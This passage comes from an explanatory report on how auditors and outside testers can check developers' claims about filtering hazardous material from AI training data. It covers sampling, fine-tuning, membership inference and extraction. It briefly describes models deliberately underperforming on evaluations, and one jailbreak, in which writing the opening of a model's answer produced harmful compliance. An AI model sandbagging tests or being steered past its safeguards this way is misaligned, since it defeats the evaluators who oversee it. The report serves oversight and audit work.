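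(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

The chance that a sample contains no hazardous documents falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After a clean sample, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the hazardous fraction is below about 3/*n* (the rule of three). For a sample of 300,000 documents, the limit is one in 100,000. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, up to 100,000 hazardous ones could remain.

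The calculation assumes that the readers recognize every hazardous document. If they recognize only 80%, the limit rises to 125,000. Even with perfect readers, lowering the limit to 1,000 would require a clean sample of 30 million documents. At one minute per document, 300,000 documents take one person about two and a half years of full-time work, and 30 million take about 250 years. A language model could read them much faster, but the auditor would then need to know how many hazardous documents it misses.

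Whether a limit of 100,000 is reassuring depends on how many hazardous documents there were to begin with. If the unfiltered corpus was about the same size as the filtered one and one document in 1,000 was hazardous, it contained 10 million hazardous documents. A limit of 100,000 would mean the filter removed at least 99% of them. But if only one document in a million was hazardous, the unfiltered corpus contained 10,000, and a random sample of 300,000 documents would contain none of them 74% of the time even if the filter had never run. An auditor should therefore sample the raw data as well, because the result for the filtered data is hard to interpret otherwise.

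LAION-5B shows how easily random sampling can miss rare material. The 2,236 matches were about one in every 2.6 million links. An inspector who checked 300,000 random links against the same lists of hashes would have had an 89% chance of finding none, and could then have reported in good faith that the dataset passed. The inspector would have needed a sample of almost 8 million links for a 95% chance of finding at least one match.

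### Sampling near the threshold

An auditor can do much better by inspecting the documents that scored just below the filter's threshold, where the filter is most likely to have failed.

Thiel applied this idea by starting with links that had high unsafe scores. LAION later removed all links that scored above 0.45, about 176 million or roughly 3% of the dataset. Nearly all the known abuse images were above that limit. A random sample of 300,000 of the removed links would have contained about four of these images on average, with about a 98% chance of containing at least one. A sample of the same size from the whole dataset would have had an 11% chance.

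For a biology filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built, the auditor should divide the corpus into at least three groups. One is the roughly 92% of documents that the keyword list cleared, which the classifier never scored. The others are the scored documents that the filter kept, split into those well below the threshold and those close to it. In this invented example, the auditor spreads 300,000 documents evenly over the three groups:

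| Group | Documents kept | Sampled | Hazardous | Estimated residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never scored | 9.2 billion | 100,000 | 0 | Below 276,000 |
| Well below the threshold | 780 million | 100,000 | 0 | Below 23,400 |
| Just below the threshold | 20 million | 100,000 | 50 | About 10,000 |

The last group contains about 10,000 hazardous documents that the developer could remove by lowering the threshold. A random sample of the whole corpus would probably have found none of them. Sampling each group separately gives a looser limit on the first group, because fewer of the sampled documents come from it.

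A filter's worst mistakes are also in that first group. A translated protocol or a lecture that avoids technical vocabulary might contain none of the listed terms, so the classifier would never score it, and sampling near the threshold can't find it. The auditor could search the unscored group with a different method, such as a language model that searches by meaning instead of particular words. The more this method differs from the developer's filter, the less likely it is to miss the same documents.

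The auditor should also recompute some of the scores. A developer could supply scores from a newer version of the classifier than the one it used, perhaps by accident, and the borderline documents would then be the wrong ones.

### Measuring recall with known documents

An auditor can also run known hazardous documents through the filter. This takes far fewer documents than random sampling, because each one helps measure the filter's recall.

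If the filter catches all 400 test documents, its recall is above 99.25% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If it catches 392, the estimate is 98%, and the true figure probably lies between 96% and 99%. These ranges apply only to documents like those in the test, which may be why Chen and colleagues' synthetic test set misled them. A good test set would include old papers, translations, forum posts and lecture notes, and the auditor would report recall for each type. An overall average would hide a specific fault that the developer can fix, such as catching 99% of English papers but only 60% of translations.

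The auditor can combine recall with a look at the documents that the filter removed. Suppose it removed 50 million documents, and specialists judge 100 out of a random 1,000 of these to be hazardous. The filter then removed about 5 million hazardous documents. If *r* is its recall, the number that remain is

residual = hazardous documents removed × (1 − *r*) / *r*

With a recall of 98%, this gives a residual of about 102,000. A recall of 96% to 99% gives a range of roughly 50,000 to 210,000, before allowing for error in the sample of removed documents. The specialists have read 1,400 documents instead of 300,000, and have estimated the residual rather than only setting an upper limit on it.

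This method requires the developer to keep what it removed, or at least a random sample of it, which LAION didn't do. Storing the discarded documents securely would cost little compared with training, although a collection made up mostly of documents on hazardous biology would need strong protection against theft.

A high score on a copy of the filter doesn't show that the filter ran on the whole corpus. To test both the filter's accuracy and its coverage, the auditor could plant the documents in the raw data before filtering, spread across all the sources and training stages, and then check which ones survive. If the filter removes 98% of the planted documents from the web crawl and none from the scientific papers added in midtraining, it probably never ran on the papers. The auditor would then give the developer a list of the surviving documents to delete before training. Harmless documents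 about stand-in agents, like those in the EleutherAI trial, would reduce the danger, provided that the filter treats them as it would treat documents about the real agents. The auditor can't run this test after training has finished.

### Whether the data shown is the data used

All these methods measure the dataset the developer presents to the auditor, but they can't show that the developer trained the model on that dataset alone. EleutherAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its own trial, and lists as future work a way for evaluators to confirm that their program ran as specified, on the data they were promised.

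The problem remains even when the dataset is public. After Thiel's report, Stability AI told 404 Media it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B. Google said it had used LAION-400M, the smaller predecessor, only for the first research version of its Imagen model, which it never released. Anyone could inspect the LAION datasets, but doing so didn't help check either statement.

A larger sample wouldn't help, because the auditor would only learn more about what may be the wrong dataset. Goyal and colleagues studied a similar problem by simulating audits of small classifiers in which a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. They found that access to the model's internal workings was decisive for catching this. The comparison is loose, since they tested small models and did not examine training data, but in both cases the auditor needs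 evidence that the developer can't easily swap for something else.

Some of that evidence comes from ordinary investigation. An auditor can compare the number of tokens in the dataset with the number in the training logs, interview engineers separately, or watch the data being loaded when training starts. These checks make it harder to hide a substituted dataset, but a developer that controls the computers could still arrange what the auditor sees. Ruling that out would require a technical link between the dataset and the released weights.

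The gap matters most if the developer is dishonest, which LAION was not. It described its filter in detail, published the scores and seems to have believed that the filter worked. Inspection is well suited to catching honest mistakes like this, which are probably more common than fraud. A developer that has made one has no reason to show the auditor a different dataset.

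## The case for testing what the model knows

Testing the released model avoids the problem of a substituted dataset, at least when the weights are public. (Through an API, a developer could in principle give testers a different version.)

People who favor testing also argue that it measures the danger more directly. A terrorist who downloads a model gets the weights, not the training data. The danger therefore depends mostly on whether the model can explain things like how to make a virus spread more easily, not on how complete the filter logs are or whether the developer had any relevant papers to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses similar reasoning to recommend filtering, since nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. Rathi and Radford note that for information with both good and bad uses, developers really care about which capabilities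 reach the user. Once the weights are public, users can reach nearly everything the model knows.

Testing also needs little cooperation from the developer. Anyone with access to the model can ask it questions, a second tester can repeat the work, and the developer reveals no trade secrets. A high score is easy to interpret, because a model that reliably answers expert questions about dangerous viruses has that knowledge, whatever its developer removed. Low scores are harder to interpret, as two controlled experiments show.

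### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing). The comparison model used the unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team removed every document that the keyword list flagged, at both stages. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same in pretraining, but in annealing they kept the flagged documents that the classifier cleared, so they removed 5.0% of the annealing documents instead of 9.4%. They repeated a little of the filtered data to reach the same total, so the amount of training can't explain a difference in scores.

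The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,200 questions on biology that is harmless in itself but would help someone trying to develop a weapon. One question asks which viral vector can carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The team stopped training once its models could score about 50%.

Models can sometimes pick the right option without knowing the subject, for example when the right answer tends to be the longest. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions of the test. One keeps only multiple-choice questions that resist such shortcuts. The other, called cloze, hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze version. On the multiple-choice version they scored below the unfiltered model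 but did not fall as close to chance. The team saw no overall loss of ability outside biology.

The team also applied circuit breaking to models trained without the filter. This later treatment scrambles a model's internal activity when the model encounters a hazardous subject. On the multiple-choice questions, the treated models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones. A tester with only those scores would have wrongly guessed that the treated models had the cleaner data.

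The experiment favored filtering in one respect, because the team drew its keyword list from a collection of papers that comes with WMDP-Bio, so the filter targeted the same subjects as the test. A filter built from other sources might affect scores on this benchmark less, even if it removed just as much dangerous material. Developers can also train or filter with a public benchmark in mind, so outside testers have good reason to write new questions and keep them secret.

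### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a much smaller effect when they tested their pairs of filtered and unfiltered models on multiple-choice questions from WMDP. At the threshold they highlighted, the filter reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on their tests of harmless abilities.

They describe this as a 33% relative reduction. A hurried reader might think that the model lost a third of its score, but it lost 2.9 points out of 33.7, or about 9%. The 33% comes from first subtracting the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

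(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. This is a reasonable way to measure the effect, since filtering can't be expected to push a model below chance if it isn't underperforming on purpose. But it doesn't show how little the unfiltered model knew. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By that formula, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%.

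The two teams used different models, data and filters, so their results could differ for many reasons. Because they differ, there is no typical score for a filtered model, and an outsider who measures 31% can't look up whether a working filter should produce that score.

### How many questions an outsider needs

A small gap between two models could easily be luck. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers often aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two models with true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of questions that each must answer is roughly

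*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. For Anthropic's two scores this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.223 + 0.213) / 0.029² ≈ 4,070

WMDP-Bio has 1,200 questions, less than a third of that number, so a tester using it would detect the gap only about one time in three. Chen and colleagues report margins of ±0.4 points, which are tighter than a single pass through even 4,000 questions would give. They presumably averaged over several runs or measured a narrower kind of error.

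Larger effects take far fewer questions to detect. About 90 would be enough to distinguish a model that scores 50% from one that scores 30%. A tester can also use fewer questions by giving both models the same ones and comparing their answers one by one. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, about 1,900 questions would be enough to detect Anthropic's gap.

All these figures require the tester to have both models, and an outsider usually has only the released one. Asking that model more questions would give a more precise score, but wouldn't show what it would have scored without the filter. Another company's model of the same size is a poor substitute, because its training data differs in many other ways that could easily change the score by more than 2.9 points.

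The best available substitute is probably to score many open models on both harmless and hazardous biology questions, then check whether the model in question does worse on the hazardous ones than its score on the harmless ones would predict. A model that is excellent at cell biology but near chance on virology would stand out. An effect as small as Anthropic's would probably be indistinguishable from ordinary variation between models.

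### Other reasons for a low score

Even a large unexplained gap could have a cause other than filtering. The table gives the main alternatives and a test for each.

| Possible cause | Test that helps separate it from filtering |
|---|---|
| Refusal training: the model has the knowledge but declines to share it | Use a version without refusals, or write the opening of the answer for the model |
| Later unlearning: the developer suppressed the knowledge after pretraining | Fine-tune on harmless text, then on a little hazardous text, and look for a quick recovery |
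| Deliberate underperformance: the model recognizes the test and answers badly | Look for scores below chance, then train on some correct answers and retest |
| General weakness: the model knows little about anything difficult | Ask harmless questions of similar difficulty |
| Poor prompting: the tester asked badly | Add worked examples, vary the format and allow several attempts |

Refusals are the easiest problem to deal with if the developer helps. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the biosecurity organization's tests of the version OpenAI planned to launch and of a "railfree" (or helpful-only) version, which lacks the usual refusals. In April 2026, SecureBio had a week to test GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's blocking of biological content switched off. GPT-5.5 outscored all the human experts on SecureBio's knowledge tests, so it had knowledge of the subject regardless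 of what OpenAI had removed from its training data. SecureBio would have learned very little from a low score with the blocking on, because the blocking itself could have caused it.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. Meta reports that its Muse Spark model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had yet observed. Evaluation awareness means that a model shows signs of recognizing a test. Such a model doesn't necessarily answer badly, but a model would need to recognize a test before it could deliberately underperform on it.

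A clumsy attempt to hide knowledge would push the score below chance. On 1,200 four-option questions, a model that guesses will score under 22.5% only about 2% of the time. But a tester couldn't distinguish a model that deliberately picks answers at random from one that doesn't know them by score alone. To tell them apart, the tester could train the model on a few hundred correct answers and then ask it different questions. A model would learn little virology from a few hundred answers, so a large improvement would suggest hidden knowledge. It could also mean that the model had learned the format of the test, so the tester should first train it on harmless questions in the same format.

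In their prompting tests, O'Brien and colleagues showed each model 16 solved questions before the real one, and separately ran an automated search for a string of characters that would draw out more correct answers. An outsider who skips this kind of work could conclude that a filter succeeded when the model answered wrongly only because the question was badly worded.

A model can also be weak in a single field for reasons other than filtering. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July by US and UK government testers, evaluated an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Xinmei Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The news site The Decoder thought the result fitted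 allegations that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation. A model trained this way may acquire the original model's strengths unevenly. Moonshot announced that it had removed cybersecurity data for a later model, K3.1 Pro, but not for K3. If it had said the same about K3 in July, many readers would have taken the low score as confirmation.

### Why fine-tuning reveals more than questions

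Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of texts. It lets a tester measure how quickly a model learns a subject, as well as how much knowledge it already shows. A model that has the knowledge but suppresses it may need only a little training to recover it, much less than a model that never had it would need to learn it. *Deep Ignorance* quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can restore a hidden ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise concludes that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it.

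O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on papers about weapons-relevant biology for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates), using about 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but remained well below the unfiltered one. According to the paper, attackers can consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

The team also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change, but the circuit-broken models quickly started to answer correctly again. They can't have learned the virology from the Wikipedia articles, so they must have known it already. This test is especially convenient for outsiders because it requires no hazardous text.

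The larger test isn't very expensive either, at least for small models. Training takes roughly six computing operations per parameter per token, so the full run on one of these models needs

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

That is about nine hours on one H100 chip at 40% of its maximum speed. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters would take far longer and need many chips at once. Assembling the texts may be a greater obstacle than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Their defense of filtering relies on this difficulty, because they concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot for an attacker who already knows how to fine-tune.

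OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss before its release took so many resources that the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the tests. The assessors spent several weeks on the review and got OpenAI to change parts of the procedure. This was useful scrutiny of a release decision, but it examined OpenAI's own test and was not an independent measurement.

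API users can't do most of this. Some companies offer fine-tuning through an API, but they control the training and can block hazardous texts. With open weights, the tester controls everything, including whether the model refuses.

How fast a model relearns a subject is still an imperfect guide to its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that relatively little fine-tuning could undo genuine filtering in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. A tester who assumed that fast relearning always means hidden knowledge would have wrongly accused the developer of not filtering the data.

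Slow relearning can also be misleading. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the main corpus but also trained the model, at intervals, to get worse at predicting such text. Compared with filtering alone, this meant an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. So the model that best resisted relearning had seen medical text during pretraining. That might not matter to someone who cares only about the danger. But if a developer said it had removed all such text from training, the claim would be false, and this test would seem to support it.

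The method also suits some filtering claims better than others. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose developers had filtered out toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a few documents but can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with harmful requests, from almost anywhere. Quick relearning of toxic language is therefore weak evidence that a developer did not filter the data.

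### Two filtered models that outsiders tested

Outsiders have tried some of these methods on Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, describes BioRiskEval, a set of tests for whether someone could restore the missing abilities. The testers measured how well the model could predict viral genomes, the effect of mutations on a virus's fitness, and a virus's ability to cause disease.

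Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning quickly recovered knowledge excluded from pretraining in some cases. It also describes tests with linear probes, simple statistical tools that look for information in a model's internal activity. The probes suggested that some useful signals were present before any fine-tuning.

This is good evidence against part 5 of a filtering claim, that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. The testers could tell that the filter did not give enough protection, but not whether it had let some viral genomes through, because a model trained on an enormous amount of other DNA could have worked out some of the same patterns from related sequences.

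Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026, came with a more specific claim about cybersecurity. The news report *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) says that the company removed cyber-related data from the "training corpus" and from the exercises it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. The original pretraining data may still have contained plenty about hacking, even though "training corpus" sounds like it covers all the data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, and Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) says that the company removed the data at midtraining and reinforcement learning.

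Moonshot published a comparison with an unfiltered version of its model, which is unusual for a commercial developer. On the company's own test of writing working attacks on software such as the Linux kernel, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but Maier points out that 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

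FAR.AI, an outside research group, tested the released model in November. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

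The low rate of compliance was therefore mostly due to refusal training, and a tester who had only asked direct questions could have mistaken it for ignorance. The result doesn't contradict Moonshot's claim, though. The company claimed only that removing the data had reduced the model's hacking ability by 9.5 points, and the claim didn't cover chemistry or biology. Compliance also doesn't show competence, because a model can agree to help and then give instructions that don't work.

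To check the 9.5 points, an outsider would need the version that Moonshot trained without removing the data. Publishing that version would defeat the purpose of the removal, but Moonshot could let a trusted tester run it on the company's own computers. By the formula above, detecting a gap between 90.5% and 81.0% takes only about 210 tasks per version. The tester could write those tasks without showing them to Moonshot first, which would give an independent estimate of the removal's effect. The tester would still have to take Moonshot's word that the two versions differed only in their training data.

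## Searching a model for traces of particular documents

Asking a model about virology reveals something about its knowledge but little about where that knowledge came from, which searching for traces of a particular text can help show. If a developer says it removed every weapons-relevant paper, but the released model can reproduce the methods section of one verbatim, the developer missed at least one copy, even if the model's benchmark scores are low. Most training texts leave much fainter traces.

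### Membership inference

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest test uses the model's loss on the text, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token from the ones before it. For a text of *n* tokens,

loss = −(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

where *p*₁ is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came first, and so on. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the tester sets a threshold and flags any text whose loss falls below it. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags by mistake.

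Some texts are easier to predict than others. A nursery rhyme has a low loss in almost any model, while a dense virology paper may have a high one even if the developer trained on it. Stronger tests therefore compare the model's loss on a text with that of a reference model, ideally a near-identical one trained without the text.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 small reference models to test whether particular texts were in a model's training data. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one; guessing gives 0.5. Under normal training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was only 0.55 on their largest model, which had a billion parameters.

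In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) created close to ideal conditions for the test. They re-ran the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with extra documents inserted into the data. These documents came from 7,814 pairs matched for type and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document of each pair went in. Their reference model was the institute's own version, trained on the same data without the insertions.

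Training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. That effect was obvious across thousands of documents, but it varied too much between documents to identify most of them individually. The loss alone gave an AUC of 0.519. Using the reference model raised it to 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A refined version caught 8.8%.

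When few of the candidate documents were in the training data, most flags from a test with error rates like these are wrong. Suppose a tester checks 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the data. A test that detects 3.8% of those 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 8 documents correctly and about 998 wrongly.

Repetition helps a lot. The test caught 6% of research papers that appeared once in the data, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight, although the figures for repeated papers are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs. Later training has the opposite effect. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the run kept at most about a fifth of their initial effect by the end. (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the temporary effect in a protocol for proving which data produced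 a model.)

Testing many documents together works much better. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the data. This suits filtering claims, which concern categories of documents. But the unseen documents must be comparable to the suspected ones. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, more than 99.9% of tests wrongly indicated that the papers had been in the training data. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, so the model had become better at predicting arXiv papers in general. This improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra effect of training on a particular paper.

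### Why outsiders can't establish the false positive rate

Researchers who train their own models can make the comparison fair, but Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders who test a commercial model can't. A novelist who suspects that a company used her book, for example, can't retrain the model without it to see how often the test is wrong.

She could instead try the test on other texts she knows the model has never seen, such as papers published after its cutoff date. But these mention new events and methods, so the model may predict them worse for that reason alone, making the test seem more accurate than it is. Papers from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but comparing them wouldn't show how well the test works on older papers. The developer may also have collected its journal articles long before the official date.

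An author could also compare how well a model predicts a published text and its unpublished drafts, but publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have picked Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its data, the model would still predict the published version better, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles.

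The same could easily happen with a famous paper on a dangerous virus. A precise filter removes the paper but keeps the harmless news stories and policy debates about it, which repeat its title, terms and conclusions. The model might then predict the paper unusually well, and the test result would wrongly count against a developer whose filter had worked as intended.

### Random marks planted in advance

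A publisher can avoid this problem by making a random choice before anyone collects the text. For example, it could draw one string from a list of 1,000 meaningless strings and hide it in the web pages of its virology papers. Once a model is released, the publisher measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the training data did not include those pages, there is only a 1% chance that the chosen string's loss will be among the ten lowest.

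More generally, if the publisher accuses the developer only when its string ranks among the lowest *k* out of *N*, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. This holds whatever else the developer trained on, as long as the string did not influence other pages. The test doesn't require retraining the model, but the publisher needs access to its token probabilities.

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) tested marks of this kind, including an invisible one that replaces ordinary letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets. In small models, marking more documents made detection easier, though marking more than about 200 helped little further. The paper also tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, using random-looking codes already present in StackExchange posts. The test reliably detected codes that occurred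 at least 90 times in the training data. One marked article would therefore probably not be enough, but a journal could put the same mark on a few hundred.

A journal could check filtering claims by putting one mark in its hazardous papers and a different mark in a similar number of harmless ones. If a model showed traces of only the harmless mark, the developer must have collected papers from the journal, and something probably removed the hazardous ones before training. This would be unusually good evidence for a filter, but it would cover only one source, and the method can't detect unmarked copies that are already online. A developer's text extraction might also strip out hidden marks, in which case the journal would find neither.

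### Extracting passages word for word

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce a training text. Reproducing a long, unpredictable passage is convincing evidence that the model was trained on it, because the passage could have continued in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues put the false positive rate at roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. For example, if a tester tries 1,000 prompts and the passage had a trillion equally plausible continuations (an invented figure), the chance of a false match is about one in a billion.

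Some released models can reproduce very long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without having to get around any safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. Few texts are as widely copied as Harry Potter, and a specialist paper on viruses is presumably much harder to extract than an ordinary novel.

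Short matches are weaker evidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a larger OLMo 2 model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for unseen passages about 24% as often as for passages in its training data. They recommend always running the same procedure on comparable unseen text, and counting a passage as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than the results on unseen text would explain. Zhang and colleagues' worry about fair comparisons applies here too, but the comparison can be much less exact when the match is long enough.

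A tester with access to token probabilities can find memorized passages that the model would practically never output, all of which someone who can only read its answers would miss. In tests of Llama 3.1 70B on books, Cooper and colleagues set probability thresholds for memorized 50-token passages as low as 10^-27. It would take about 10^27 attempts to produce a passage with that probability by sampling. But its average probability per token is about 29%, which was higher than the comparison book could account for.

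A model can also complete a text that its developer removed. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, took sequences that a model could complete, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. When they also deleted partial matches, it completed about 1%. Most of the sequences that were still completed had near-copies elsewhere in the data or followed an easy pattern such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which used the same experimental design on another model, found that many of the memorized sequences were software licenses and other boilerplate.

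Near-copies are a serious problem for a novelist who must prove that a company used her book, but they matter less when testing a filtering claim, because a near-copy of a dangerous protocol is also hazardous and the filter should have caught it. Boilerplate and quotation are a bigger problem for these tests. A model might reproduce a virology paper's abstract because its training data included a harmless database containing the abstract, so a tester should try to extract the laboratory steps. A tester who succeeds can't safely publish the result as proof, but could show it to the developer or a regulator.

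Liu and colleagues also built fine-tuning datasets that shared no long run of words with a chosen text but still taught a model to complete it. A developer could therefore search its data for a paper, truthfully report no match, and still have taught its model the paper's text. For similar reasons, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target".

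### Rare tokens in the vocabulary

Before training a model, a developer builds a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The usual method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the neighboring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. A long phrase gets its own token only if it was common in that sample, so the tokenizer's vocabulary gives some clues about what the developer collected.

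*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis from September 2025, found Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites among the roughly 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's tokenizer. But a phrase's presence in the vocabulary shows only that it was in the text sample used to build the tokenizer. The tokenizer extends the one for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* card, so OpenAI may have drawn much of that sample long before it filtered the data for gpt-oss.

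*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* therefore also looks for signs in the models themselves. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The embeddings of unused tokens should shrink during training, but those of many of the spam phrases were unusually large. The analysis then asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss models to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens four times each. Both gpt-oss models correctly translated a phrase about watching explicit videos for free all four times, and the GPT-5 models did so two or three times. On some other phrases, every model failed all four times. A model receives such a phrase as a single number and can't work out its meaning from the characters, so a correct translation suggests that the phrase was in the training data.

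One reader objected that many things affect the size of an embedding, and that only controlled experiments could show what the size means. The translations are better evidence, but they don't show where a phrase came from. Phrases that the models could translate tended to appear more often on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Some projects there contain lists of words for moderators to block, so a model could have learned the name of a pornography site from one of those lists.

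This method is even less useful for hazardous biology. The names of dangerous viruses and toxins are common in news stories and textbooks, so a token for one of them would not show whether the data included instructions for making it.

### What a search can refute or confirm

Suppose a developer's raw data contained 1,000 known hazardous papers, and an outsider runs a membership test on all of them. Suppose also that the test has the 3.8% true positive rate and 1% false positive rate that Banaei and colleagues measured with their reference model, an assumption that favors the outsider.

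| What the developer did | Papers left in the data | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran no filter | 1,000 | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Ran a filter with 98% recall | 20 | 0.8 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| Removed every paper | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

These are averages, and chance would typically move the lower totals by about three. The outsider could tell a missing filter from a working one, but couldn't tell 98% recall from perfect recall. Even the easier distinction depends on knowing the false positive rate. If it were really 4% for these papers, a developer that had removed all of them would get about 40 flags and look as if it had run no filter.

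Extraction has far fewer false positives but misses far more documents. Suppose the outsider can extract 1% of the papers that were in the training data and never extracts one that wasn't. If the filter missed 20 papers, the chance of extracting none of them is 0.99^20, or about 82%. For someone who initially thought it equally likely that the filter had missed 20 papers or none, a single successful extraction would reduce the chance of complete removal to zero, but an unsuccessful search would raise it only from 50% to 55%.

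If 1% of the papers in the training data can be extracted, the outsider would almost certainly have extracted one had all 1,000 been included, so the unsuccessful search suggests that some filter ran. If only one paper in 100,000 can be extracted, the search would find nothing 99% of the time even without a filter. Results from Hayes and colleagues suggest that rates may be this low. Of the 1,000 texts that their test flagged most confidently, 713 were in the training data, yet even the easiest of these would have taken more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. The outsider should therefore first try the same search on harmless papers from the same journals. Recovering some of those but none of the hazardous ones would be some evidence that the hazardous papers were filtered out.

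Formal definitions can reflect the same asymmetry. *Dataset Inference* (2021) describes a test to show that someone trained a model on a stolen dataset. The test returns either proof, with a false positive rate below a chosen limit, or "inconclusive", so it cannot clear someone who is wrongly accused.

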